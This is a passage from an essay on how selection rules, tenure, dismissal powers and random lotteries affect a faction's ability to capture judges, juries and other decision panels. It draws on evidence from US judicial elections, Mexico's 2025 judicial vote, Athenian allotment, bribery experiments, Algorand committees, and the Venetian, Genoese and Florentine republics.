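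Pressure may be stronger when the judge's own party has a stake in the case. *Partisan Justice*, by Shepherd and Kang, examined election disputes that state courts decided between 2005 and 2014. According to the Augusta Free Press, the link between contributions and partisan votes disappeared among judges in their last term before compulsory retirement. If that finding holds up, the way a faction gains influence depends on the kind of case. A company benefits mostly from choosing the right judge, while a party in an election dispute can also count on the judge needing its support to win another term.

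### Independence and skill

Some evidence is more favourable to elections. In *Professionals or Politicians* (2010), Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner compared state supreme courts, measuring independence by how willing judges were to vote against their own party. As Canes-Wrone and colleagues summarise it, independence didn't vary significantly between partisan elections, nonpartisan elections, retention votes and reappointment. The study also found that elected judges wrote more opinions, while other courts cited appointed judges' opinions more often. These findings are a reason not to assume that appointment makes people independent. But a judge can defy her party and still please her donors, so the measure misses some of the influence that concerns Kang and Shepherd. The comparison also covers only a few years and can't fully separate the effects of the selection system from those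 of other differences between states.

Elliott Ash and Bentley MacLeod, in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality* (2021), used rule changes to study the effect of selection alone. When a state changes how it picks judges, those chosen under the old and new systems sit on the same court, hear similar cases and face the same rules for keeping the job. Between 1947 and 1994, judges chosen through nonpartisan elections or merit commissions wrote opinions that later courts cited more often than those of judges chosen in partisan elections. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality and a worse one of honesty, since a captured judge can write well. But the result suggests that taking parties out of selection can bring in more skilled judges, even though Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that nonpartisan ballots expose judges to more pressure afterwards.

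### Mexico's judicial elections

Mexico has gone further than any American state in electing judges. In June 2025, Mexicans voted on more than 2,600 federal and local judicial posts, including all nine seats on the Supreme Court. Only about 13% of registered voters took part. They faced long lists of unfamiliar names, and many received printed guides, known as *acordeones*, showing whom to pick. All nine Supreme Court winners had appeared on such guides. Critics blamed the governing party, Morena, for the guides, but it denied responsibility.

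Low turnout makes that kind of organisation powerful. A group that brings 3% of registered voters to the polls supplies almost a quarter of the votes when turnout is 13%, but only a twentieth when turnout is 60%. The guides show how a faction could install judges without bribing or threatening anyone, though they don't prove that the party controls the winners, some of whom might have won anyway.

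The other worry was capture by criminal groups. Defensorxs, a Mexican civil-society organisation, publicised about 20 candidates whom it considered risky, some because of alleged links to drug cartels. One of them, Silvia Delgado, had been a defence lawyer for the cartel leader Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, and she won a post as a criminal judge in Ciudad Juárez. Defending a notorious client is ordinary legal work and no evidence of capture, but voters choosing among so many names had little chance to tell a defence lawyer from a cartel's candidate.

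So far, most of the concern is about how judges are selected. Pressure on sitting judges may come later, because lower-court judges can run for re-election and will need the support of whoever can mobilise voters. An elected disciplinary tribunal can also punish or remove judges during their terms. If one party can use its guides to fill that tribunal, it gains some hold even over judges it didn't choose.

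### Reappointment, promotion and life tenure

An appointed judge who wants another term still has someone to please, though critics of judicial elections often treat appointment as the cure. In Virginia and South Carolina, legislators, who answer to voters, decide whether supreme court justices stay. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that justices facing reappointment, most of them in those two states, became more likely to uphold death sentences as public support rose. They responded about as strongly as justices facing partisan elections.

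By contrast, a study summarised by the Death Penalty Information Center found that public support for the death penalty affected both who sat on elected supreme courts and how they voted, but had no measurable effect on unelected ones. Unelected judges include some with secure tenure and some who need reappointment, and grouping them together may hide the pressure on the second group. Dippel and Poyker also found no rise in sentences before reappointment among Virginia's trial judges, but that doesn't show that the judges ignore the legislature. Unlike voters, who may pay attention only around an election, legislators can watch judges all the time, so a judge who wants to please them has no reason to wait until the last year of a term.

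Japan's career judges depend on their superiors for postings as well as renewal. They serve renewable ten-year terms, and the Supreme Court's administrative office moves them between courts every few years, which can mean a desirable post in Tokyo or a small branch office far away. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen followed these careers in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (2001). They found that judges who had ruled against the governing party's position on sensitive questions, such as whether Japan's military was constitutional, tended to get worse postings afterwards than comparable colleagues.

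Few judges made such rulings, and scholars disagree about whether politicians or senior judges were behind the postings. The data also cover only what happened to judges who defied the government, so they don't show how many others held back to avoid the same treatment. But a faction doesn't have to punish many judges if the rest of the profession can see where those judges were sent. The postings also didn't require anyone to dismiss a judge or break the rules on tenure.

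Judges with life tenure don't have to fear losing their jobs, but they can still hope for promotion. In *Courting the President* (2016), Ryan Black and Ryan Owens studied federal appeals judges, who serve for life. When a Supreme Court seat was vacant, judges with a realistic chance of promotion voted more often as the president would have liked, while other judges' voting didn't change. Only a few judges are in this position at a time, so life tenure still greatly reduces pressure. But it also makes the original choice of judge more valuable, since a faction that installs a federal judge may benefit for thirty years.

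### Dismissal at will

An official whom the president can dismiss at any time has less freedom than a judge with a fixed term, who can decide freely until the next vote. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote to them that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' protection from dismissal at will in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a precedent that had stood since 1935.

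Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result as a form of democratic control. He wrote that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president so that the president can answer "to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). This is a serious argument about policy, since voters can't easily punish a commissioner whom no elected official controls, but it is much weaker for a checkpoint. If a commission has to approve a merger and the president's friends own one of the companies, a president who can dismiss the commissioners can decide the case.

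The ruling may also affect other judges. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court left open whether Congress can still protect the judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, who do not have life tenure. It also left open whether presidents can directly remove lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint, and its reasoning may affect the administrative law judges who hear cases inside agencies. These judges decide disputes between citizens and the government, so their independence matters for the same reason a trial judge's does.

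In the case that left Federal Reserve governors protected, the Supreme Court held that the administration had failed to let Governor Lisa Cook argue her side before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Such a hearing still allows a president to remove someone on good grounds, but it slows removals on bad grounds and makes the reasons public.

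To limit the damage elsewhere, Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Either rule would make it harder for a president's appointees to approve something alone. But a president who can dismiss the minority's members can also leave their seats empty. The commission then can't act, which helps any faction that wants to escape regulation.

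The effect of the ruling will be hard to measure. The sentencing studies work because electoral pressure rises and falls with the electoral calendar, but the threat of dismissal is constant. Huber and Gordon warned that a flat pattern can mean either that judges ignore voters or that they always obey them, so a commission under complete control could also look steady. Researchers would have to compare its decisions before and after the ruling, but the president has been replacing its members in the meantime, which complicates the comparison.

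### Which rules matter more than the label

Who can dismiss the decision-maker, and for what reasons, probably matters most. A president who can remove a commissioner before she signs doesn't need to wait for her term to end. Whether the term is renewable, and who renews it, comes next. Renewal by voters is a poor defence when a well-funded group controls what they hear, and so is renewal by legislators when the faction already runs the legislature. A long term alone helps less than it seems to, since Pennsylvania's judges changed their sentencing before elections held only once every ten years.

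Kang and Shepherd propose giving state supreme court justices a single long term. This would end the pressure of re-election, whether voters or a governor had chosen the justice. It would work better with strict limits on dismissal and on the jobs a justice could take afterwards. An appointed justice under these rules would have more freedom than an appointed justice who needed the governor's approval every six years.

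Whether judges are elected or appointed still affects who gets the job. Partisan elections give donors and parties influence over the choice, and appointment gives it to the governor. If the link between money and judges' votes comes mostly from selection, a faction's best opportunity to influence the court is when judges are chosen, and even the most secure tenure doesn't remove it.

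## How not knowing who will decide protects a decision

A faction that wants something from an elected or appointed judge usually knows who she is years before the case it cares about reaches her court. In that time it can donate to her campaigns, help her career or find out what frightens her. If nobody knows who will decide until the day of the decision, the faction can't do any of this beforehand.

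The future members of the panel don't know they will be chosen either, so they can't offer their votes for sale and have no reason to get to know the people who might buy them. The faction can still hope that the draw picks its supporters, or wait for the draw and then act quickly.

### The odds of a friendly panel

Suppose that a share p of the pool will reliably vote as the faction wants, and that everyone else will vote the other way. If the panel has n members and the faction needs k votes, its chance of winning is

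P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from i = k to i = n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. Each term is the chance of drawing exactly i loyalists, and the sum covers every result that gives the faction enough votes. This binomial formula treats each seat as an independent draw, which is accurate enough when the pool is much larger than the panel.

If a faction has 30% of the pool, a full grand jury of 23 will include about seven of its loyalists on average, five short of the 12 needed to indict. The chance of drawing at least 12 is about 2%. If the faction's share grows by half, to 45%, that chance rises to about 31%, nearly 15 times as high. A faction therefore has much more to gain from changing who is in the pool than from waiting for a lucky draw.

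Repeated attempts also help a faction. If one with 30% of the pool can try three new panels, as prosecutors sometimes can after a grand jury declines to indict, its chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.979³, or about 6%. With 45% of the pool, it is about 68%.

Larger panels make luck less important. A faction with 45% of the pool would win a majority on a 23-member panel in 31% of draws, but on a 501-member panel in only about 1%. If the faction has more than half of the pool, a larger panel helps it. The size of the country hardly matters. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many*, proved a related result for panels that choose among several options. The panel size needed to come close to the whole population's best choice depends on the number of options and the accuracy required, not on the size of the population. They also note that a purely random draw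 always has some chance of producing the worst possible panel.

The lottery looks safer than it is if we assume that everyone outside the faction will oppose it. If a fifth of the other jurors happen to agree with the faction in a particular case, its effective share is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44, and its chance of getting 12 votes out of 23 rises from 2% to 28%. A random panel protects well against a demand that almost everyone else would reject, but much less well against one that many people find reasonable. This isn't capture if those people reached their view honestly, but a faction that controls what the jurors hear can create the extra support itself.

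### Why the decision rule matters

The same draw can protect a checkpoint very well against a faction that wants approval but hardly at all against one that wants a refusal. A trial jury of 12 that must be unanimous is the extreme case. A faction with 30% of the pool would fill all 12 seats, and so be able to force a conviction, only about once in 1.9 million draws (0.3¹²). But a single loyalist can block a conviction, and about 99% of draws would include at least one (1 − 0.7¹²). Even a faction with 5% of the pool would get a loyalist onto 46% of such juries.

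The table gives the chances for a faction with 30% of the pool, again assuming that everyone else votes against it.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of forcing approval | Votes needed to block | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 23 | 2% | 12 | 2% |
| 12, with only 16 present | 0.03% | 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.2% | 4 | 51% |
| 12 of 12 | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 | 99% |

Only the first rule treats the two kinds of faction alike. Attendance can matter as much as the lottery. When seven grand jurors stay home, the crime family's chance of blocking an indictment rises from 2% to 55%, even though the pool, the draw and the number of votes required stay the same.

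The best rule depends on which mistake would be worse. If a checkpoint exists to stop a government from imprisoning its critics, a wrongful approval does the most damage, so requiring unanimity makes sense. The same rule would be dangerous for a panel that had to approve the arrest of officials planning a coup, since the plotters would need only one ally on the panel to block it. Prosecutors can usually retry a case after a jury fails to agree, but each new jury has the same 99% chance of including a loyalist. A simple majority of a large panel protects against both kinds of faction, but without the extra protection that unanimity gives a defendant.

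### Before the draw and after it

Suppose a court draws a 23-member grand jury from half a million adults. Before the draw, a faction would have to win over 150,000 of them to get a 2% chance of controlling the jury's decision, and about 250,000 to get an even chance. After the draw it needs only 12 people, roughly 20,000 times fewer, and anyone who learns the jurors' names knows whom to approach.

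After the draw, the panel's main protection is that the faction has little time. The faction has to identify the jurors, find out which of them have debts or vulnerable relatives, approach them without alerting the police, and convince them that it will keep its promises or carry out its threats. That is hard in an afternoon and much easier over several months. If a faction had a 1% chance each week of reaching enough jurors (an invented figure), it would have about a 54% chance over the 18 months that a federal grand jury can normally serve. The time between the draw and the decision should therefore be as short as the work allows.

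This is a reason to draw a new panel for each case, or at least to keep the panel from knowing which cases it will hear. A long-serving grand jury starts with the full protection of a random draw, but by its second year a faction that has found out who the jurors are can influence them in advance, almost as it would a judge.

### Athenian courts on the morning of trial

Ancient Athens left only a few hours between seating a jury and its verdict. According to Lanni (2026), in *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*, the city drew 6,000 potential jurors by lot each year, probably from men aged 30 or over who had volunteered, and needed between 1,500 and 2,000 of them on a court day. Lanni writes that in the fifth century BC jurors lined up at the courts and filled the benches in order of arrival. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, a paper on how the system developed, argues that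 recognisable groups of neighbours once served in the same court for long periods, which invited corruption.

Conover notes in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms* that the Athenian politician Anytus was famous for having bribed a jury to acquit him. Athens repeatedly changed its selection procedure to prevent bribery.

By about 330 BC the procedure had become very elaborate, as Aristotle describes in *Athenian Constitution*. Jurors arrived through ten entrances, one for each of the city's tribes. Each man carried a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his home district and one of ten letters, and he dropped it into the chest for his letter. An official drew one ticket from each chest, and its owner hung the other tickets from that chest on a frame. The city chose this helper by lot because a permanent one might have tampered with the results. The official then drew black and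 white dice, one for every five men, and a white die meant that all five would serve.

Each chosen juror next drew a counter marked with the letter of a court. He showed it to the official, who put his ticket in that court's chest, and an attendant gave him a staff in the colour painted above the court's door. If he went to another court, the colours would not match. Aristotle says the purpose was to prevent anyone from gathering jurors of his choice in a particular court. Officials also used lots to assign magistrates to courts and to pick the people who ran the water clock and counted the votes.

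The trial ended the same day. According to Bers and Lanni's *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, the jurors voted by secret ballot as soon as the speeches were over, without formal discussion. To buy a majority of a 501-member jury after the draw, a litigant had to reach 251 men already on their way into court. The pool was small by modern standards, so buying half of it before the draw meant finding about 3,000 men, only 12 times as many. Athens relied much more than a modern court does on making the jury hard to corrupt after the draw.

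People still found ways around earlier versions of the allotment. *Praxagora's Court Reform* uses comedies from about 390 BC to argue that some jurors acquired several tickets with different letters, which improved their chances of getting into a court, or into a particular case where someone was offering bribes. The city then moved the allotment machines to the marketplace and made men report with their own section, where extra tickets were less useful.

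Nobody can measure how much bribery the final system prevented, since the evidence comes mostly from comedies, courtroom speeches and Aristotle's description. Conover thinks the ceremony was also meant to make ordinary citizens feel the authority of a juror. But the designers clearly took bribery seriously, because they drew lots even for jobs as minor as hanging up tickets.

### Experiments with bribes and pollution audits

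Modern experiments give better measurements, though none tests a jury. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, studied a German government plan to move officials regularly between sensitive posts. Students at the University of Bonn played 30 rounds of a game in which one player, acting as a firm, could offer money to another, acting as an official. The instructions never mentioned bribery. The firm paid a small fee to make an offer, and an official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid both players 36 talers (the game's currency), and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. Every corrupt choice also took three talers from each of the other 16 people in the session. Each time an official accepted a bribe, there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

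In an earlier experiment, the same two people had played together for all 30 rounds. Abbink instead matched firms and officials at random in every round. The average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%.

If a firm pays the official six talers and she makes the corrupt choice, both end the round with 48. If she keeps the bribe but makes the honest choice, she ends with 54 and the firm with 28. She therefore gains six talers by cheating the firm, but a firm that meets her again can stop paying. When she probably won't meet the same firm in the next round, it becomes more profitable for her to keep the bribe and make the honest choice.

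Abbink kept the game almost identical apart from the matching rule, although the two versions took place in separate sessions. The players were anonymous in both, so hiding the official's name doesn't explain the result. The matching didn't prevent contact either, because every firm could make an offer to its current official before she decided. The experiment shows what happens when a briber and an official lose their continuing relationship. This is very relevant to a juror who serves once, but the game didn't include threats or bribes paid only after the verdict, which a real briber might use.

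Later experiments mostly support this. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, people playing officials in both countries returned the favour for a bribe less often when the experimenters matched them with strangers. German players also offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) found that just as many firms offered bribes under rotation, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer bad decisions because of them. Rotation seems to work at least partly by making officials less reliable partners, even when it doesn't discourage firms from offering bribes.

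A much larger trial took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so the auditors had good reason to report whatever their clients wanted. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one would usually have cost, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

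Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new system's incentives. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories.

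But random assignment was only one of four changes. A central fund also paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work. Independent inspectors repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the inspectors'. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment contributed. They also found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy had a separate benefit.

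Once the auditors were assigned, the factories knew who they were and received several visits a year, so they had plenty of time to offer a bribe. The new system stopped a factory from picking a friendly auditor or dismissing an honest one, and the surprise checks made lying risky. This is encouraging evidence for checkpoints that combine these safeguards, though the lottery may account for only a small part of the effect.

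### Committees that choose themselves in secret

Computer scientists have gone further and designed committees whose members stay unknown until they have acted. Chen and Micali (2016) proposed this in *ALGORAND* for a digital payment network with no bank in charge. The network groups payments into batches called blocks, and a committee of about 1,500 users must agree on each block before the network adds it to a shared record. Chen and Micali borrowed from Athens, Florence and Venice the idea of choosing officials by lot, but wanted a draw that nobody could watch.

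For each draw, everyone starts from the same public random number, called the seed. Each user's computer signs the seed with a secret key and converts the signature into a number between 0 and 1. The user joins the committee if that number falls below a threshold. With a million equal users and a threshold of 0.0015, about 1,500 will qualify. Each user can make only one valid signature per draw, so they can't keep trying for a lower number. Nobody else can work out the result before the user publishes the signature, but then anyone can check it. In the version open to everybody, a user's chances depend on how much of the network's money they hold, so opening a thousand accounts doesn't help.

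A committee member reveals the proof of selection and the vote in the same message. An attacker who sees it knows whom to bribe, but the vote is already spreading through the network. Reaching agreement takes several steps, so the network draws a new committee for each one, and a member who has voted has nothing more to do in that step. Chen and Micali assume an attacker who can corrupt any user instantly, provided that honest users still hold two-thirds of the money. They also had to protect the seed, because an attacker who could influence it might control every choice of who proposes the next block, even with only a thousandth of the money.

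*IRS* (2023), a paper on how to reward Algorand's users, explains that the designers made the committee large enough for at least two-thirds of its members to be honest with high probability. By the same binomial formula, an attacker with a quarter of the pool would hold more than a third of the seats on a 23-member committee in about 20% of draws. On a committee of 1,500, the chance is below one in a billion.

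The decision rule still favors a faction that wants to block an approval rather than force one, like the loyalist on a unanimous jury. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of the voting procedure. In that model, attackers with at least a third of the money could stop a proposed block and make the network record an empty one instead, but they couldn't get the network to approve two conflicting blocks.

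*Another Look at ALGORAND* (Wang, 2019) objects that secrecy works only if the committee members want to keep it. An attacker could advertise a reward for anyone who proves that they have been selected and then votes as instructed. The attacker wouldn't need to find the members, because they would come forward. This is a serious problem for any lottery, including one for jurors, because a faction would no longer have to buy a huge share of the pool before the draw. It could offer money to everyone and pay only the few who were selected. In a court, though, a public offer of bribes would also reach the police. The jurors would have to trust a criminal to pay them, and with a secret ballot the criminal couldn't check how they had voted.

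Only part of Algorand's method would work for people who have to deliberate. Jurors need to hear evidence and question each other's reasoning, which usually means sitting together for hours or weeks, and other people in the courtroom can see their faces. A court can't replace the jury after each witness, because the people who vote need to have heard the whole case. Algorand's committees also check payments against fixed rules, while a jury may have to decide whether a witness is lying. The Athenians came closest to Algorand's speed, partly by doing without formal deliberation.

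A court could still leave some uncertainty until the end. Suppose 24 people hear a case and discuss it together, and the court then draws 12 of them to vote by majority. If the faction knew the 12 voters from the start, buying seven would guarantee the result. With the late draw, it would have to buy 13 of the 24 just to have an even chance. This would take more people's time, but everyone who voted would have heard the case.

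### Experience and reputation

A foolish decision damages a judge's professional reputation, because lawyers remember it and higher courts may criticise it. Someone who decides only once has no such reputation to protect. Athenian jurors, unlike other officials, didn't have to account for their conduct after serving. Lanni thinks that criticism from spectators, neighbours and relatives partly made up for this, but this pressure could also push a juror towards a popular but wrong verdict.

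Inexperience is the other drawback. No professional judge explained the law to an Athenian jury, and Bers and Lanni write that there was no formal way to stop a speaker from misrepresenting it. Knowledgeable jurors and spectators could only heckle. Abbink warns that rotating officials also requires spending on training and leaves people less familiar with their work, though he measured neither effect in his experiment. A panel that doesn't understand a case is more likely to believe whoever presents it most confidently, so in a technical case the lottery may protect jurors from bribery but make them easier to mislead.

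But a draw can be unpredictable without relying on beginners. Athenian jurors could return many times during their year in the pool, and Gujarat's auditors were qualified professionals. A court can keep a group of experienced judges and wait until the last moment to draw the ones who will hear each case. The judges would keep their reputations and expertise, and nobody could choose a friendly judge for a particular case.

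A lottery gives less protection when it draws from experts, because the pool is usually small and its members' names are public. Suppose a court draws three judges at random from a group of 20 and decides by majority. A faction that has captured six of the 20, the same 30% share as before, will control about 20% of the panels. That is nearly ten times its chance of getting 12 votes on a 23-member grand jury. The faction also has to win over only six people instead of 150,000, and those six will still be in the pool for the next case.

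## Lotteries against factions in Venice, Florence and early parliaments

Venice, Florence and Genoa relied on lotteries even though each drew its officials from a small, publicly known ruling class of a few hundred or a few thousand men. These men belonged to rival families and factions. They wanted to stop any one faction from shutting out the others, but not to share power with the rest of the city. Lotteries seem to have helped prevent one faction from shutting out the rest in Venice and, for several decades, in Florence. But Genoa's lottery was so badly designed that nearly half the nobles could expect to lose almost every important vote.

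### How Venice chose its doge

The doge was Venice's head of state and usually served for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the Venetians chose him in ten rounds of lots and votes. The pool was the nobles on the Great Council aged 30 or older. The council had about 480 members in 1268 and later more than 2,000.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 men | – |
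| 2 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

No group could include two members of the same family. The first two draws look redundant, since officials could have drawn nine men straight from the council. Mowbray and Gollmann, in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, suspect that officials used two draws because 480 balls are hard to mix properly in an urn and 30 are much easier.

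The lots kept candidates from knowing in advance which 41 men to bribe, and the votes added judgement. Nine men drawn at random might include one or two with poor judgement, but at least seven of the nine had to approve each of the next 40. Every vote before the last required three-quarters of the group, rounded up, which stopped a narrow majority in a small group from filling the next group with its friends. With these group sizes, even four smaller factions acting together couldn't reach the threshold without the largest faction. The final group had 41 members because an earlier version with 40 had produced a tie in 1229.

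The nine men left after the second round mattered most. If at least seven of them belonged to one large, disciplined faction, they could fill all 40 places with allies, and every later draw would produce only allies. But a faction with half the council would get at least seven of the nine only about 9% of the time. The rest of the time, it would have to bargain with its rivals or hope for better luck in a later draw.

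The person who drew the balls was probably a cheat's best target. At first this was a noble. From 1328 it was a boy called the *balotino*. On election day a senior official prayed at St Mark's and then picked the first boy he saw. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right place at the right moment, though they give no example of this. Factions could also manipulate the voting. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, jumped from 17 votes to 26 between the ninth and tenth ballots of the final group. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted, which drew other voters to Foscari, and then switched to him all at once. Foscari won and stayed in office for 34 years.

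### What the procedure did for a minority

Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how the procedure would treat two factions, each with its own candidate. They assumed that nobody changed sides and that a faction with enough votes filled the next group with as many of its own members as possible. If neither side had enough, the next group kept roughly the same balance. They ignored the ban on relatives and let a simple majority of the 41 choose the doge. The table applies their formula for a large electorate and compares the result with an ordinary majority vote and with drawing one voter's ballot at random.

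| Faction's share of voters | Venetian procedure | Majority vote | One random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 19% | 0% | 30% |
| 45% | 42% | 0% | 45% |
| 70% | 81% | 100% | 70% |

A large minority therefore had a real chance of choosing the doge, while a tiny one had almost none. A briber who wanted a 90% chance of success would need to control about 77% of the voters, compared with just over half in a majority vote. But a briber who would settle for a 10% chance would need only about 23%, which would give him no chance in a majority vote. Which system resists bribery better depends on whether the city is more worried about a minority with a small chance of winning or a faction that already controls most of the voters.

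Minorities gained bargaining power too. In an electorate of 480, a faction with 138 members (29%) was more likely than not to reach a stage at which neither side could fill the next group alone. Mowbray and Gollmann also assumed that a new doge would share a fixed reward among his supporters. In a majority vote, the average supporter gains most when the faction has just over half the voters, because extra members only shrink each share. Under the Venetian procedure, the best size was 357 of the 480, about three-quarters, so candidates had a reason to build broad alliances.

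Each extra pair of rounds helped the minority less than the one before, and a simplified version with seven rounds gives almost exactly the same odds as the original ten. Mowbray and Gollmann think the remaining complexity served as a long public ritual to show the nobles, and the city's trading partners, that everyone took the choice seriously and would accept the winner.

### Panel size and voting threshold

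Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, studied a simpler version in which one panel, drawn by lot from an assembly, elects the winner. If a faction has at least the required number of votes, its candidate wins. If neither side does, they negotiate, and Molinari assumes that each side's chance of winning then equals its share of the panel. For a panel of c members with a threshold of t votes, the minority's overall chance is

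w = Σ pₓ · (x/c), for x from c − t + 1 to t − 1, plus Σ pₓ, for x from t to c.

Here pₓ is the chance of drawing exactly x members of the minority. The first sum covers panels that have to negotiate, and the second covers panels that the minority controls outright. For a faction with 30 members in an assembly of 100, the formula gives these chances of winning:

| Votes needed | Panel of 10 | Panel of 40 |
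|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 9% | 0.03% |
| Four-fifths | 24% | 29% |
| Unanimity | 30% | 30% |

Molinari proved that raising the threshold never hurts the minority and that its chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly. A large panel hurts the minority under a simple majority, because the panel nearly always has the same majority as the assembly. But it helps the minority under a four-fifths rule, because it almost always contains enough minority members to force a negotiation. Very small minorities do better with small panels under either rule, since they may not have enough members to affect the result on a large one.

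These results depend on the Venetians having to choose a doge. When they fell short of the threshold, they had to keep negotiating. A high threshold therefore gave the minority a share in the choice, whereas on a jury it lets a minority block a decision.

Molinari also found that lotteries make it less rewarding to buy a few votes. If the whole assembly votes under a four-fifths rule, a minority with slightly less than 20% of the votes has no influence, but a few bribes could bring it to 20%, which is enough to force a negotiation. With a random panel, the minority's chance of forcing a negotiation rises gradually as it grows.

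### Other explanations for Venice's stability

Venice kept this procedure for more than five centuries, and no election stalled indefinitely. The lottery may not explain this success, because Venice differed from less stable cities in other ways. Molinari cites work by Avner Greif and David Laitin, who compared Venice with Genoa, a similar trading republic whose stronger clans found it harder to cooperate. Rules that force rivals to negotiate work only if the rivals are willing to reach a deal, and among bitter enemies such rules may lead to civil war instead.

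The office of doge was also less valuable than its elaborate election suggests. Laws strictly limited what the doge could do and prevented him from profiting from the office, and he had to pay state expenses himself. It is also hard to credit the lottery with the decline of dynasties. Of the 43 doges before 1268, seven came from the previous doge's family, compared with two of the 75 afterwards. But Venice had stopped doges from naming a co-ruler in the eleventh century, and between then and 1268 no doge came from his predecessor's family.

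In 1297 the ruling class also made it much harder for new families to join the Great Council, and 70 of the 75 doges chosen under the new procedure came from families that already had a seat that year. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) summarises work by economic historians Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler, who traced this narrowing of power to merchant families that had grown rich from long-distance trade. The lottery shared the doge's office among powerful families while they were closing the council to others, so Venice may have been stable partly because there were fewer groups to satisfy.

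### Genoa's biased lottery

Genoa rewrote its constitution in 1528 to end the long feud between its older ruling families and those that had gained power later. Until then, the two sides had divided most offices equally. The reformers declared the factions abolished and sorted all the nobles into 28 clans, which were to have equal representation. Officials drew the 400 members of the Great Council from 28 bags, one per clan. Several rounds of nominations, lots and votes then produced candidates for doge and for the eight governors, and the council chose among them by simple majority.

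To find out whom these rules favoured, *Much ado about nothing* (Molinari, 2023) simulated them with the lists of nobles from 1528, assuming that everyone voted with his faction. The newer families made up 53% of the approved nobles and the older families 47%. The newer families had at least a 95% chance of controlling the council. Since each council chose half the governors, they also had at least a 91% chance of filling all eight posts.

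The main reason was the size of the draw, since chance has little effect when a council of 400 is drawn. With Venice's small draws, a faction with 47% would have had about a 45% chance of choosing the doge, according to Mowbray and Gollmann's formula.

Giving each clan equal representation slightly hurt the older families. The Spinola clan had 227 members, 200 of them from old families, but got the same 14 or 15 seats as the Promontorio clan, whose 42 members all came from new families. Without equal representation, the newer families would still have had a 91% chance of controlling the council.

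The simulation probably exaggerates how strictly people voted by faction, and Molinari had to combine some of the bags to keep the calculation manageable. But the Genoese behaved as if they had noticed the problem. Within a few years they had an unwritten rule that the office of doge would alternate between the factions, and the few times they broke it, political turmoil followed. The Genoese reduced the role of lotteries in 1547 and abolished the clan system in 1576. The rules adopted in 1576 lasted until the republic fell in 1797.

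### Florence's bags of names

Florence used lotteries much more widely than Venice. From 1328 it filled its highest offices by lot, including those of the Signoria, an executive made up of eight priors and a chairman called the Standard-bearer of Justice. Neighbourhoods and guilds first proposed names. Then, usually about every five years, a commission of current office-holders and 80 other prominent citizens voted on each man. Officials wrote the approved names on slips, sorted them into bags by office, neighbourhood and type of guild, and kept the bags locked in the church of Santa Croce.

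When a term ended, a notary drew names in front of the outgoing officials and checked whether each man could serve. He rejected the dead, the absent, those who owed taxes and anyone under 30 (or under 40 for the chairman). A man also had to wait a year before holding the same office again, and his relatives had to wait eight months after his term. If someone failed these checks, the notary drew another name. Filling 10,375 terms between 1393 and 1479 took 34,546 draws, according to Belloc and colleagues.

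A term in the Signoria lasted only two months, which limited what a faction could gain from a lucky draw. In 1433 a government that included allies of the Albizzi family exiled Cosimo de' Medici, a banker and the city's largest lender. A year later the draw produced a government with Medici allies, who brought him home and exiled the head of the Albizzi.

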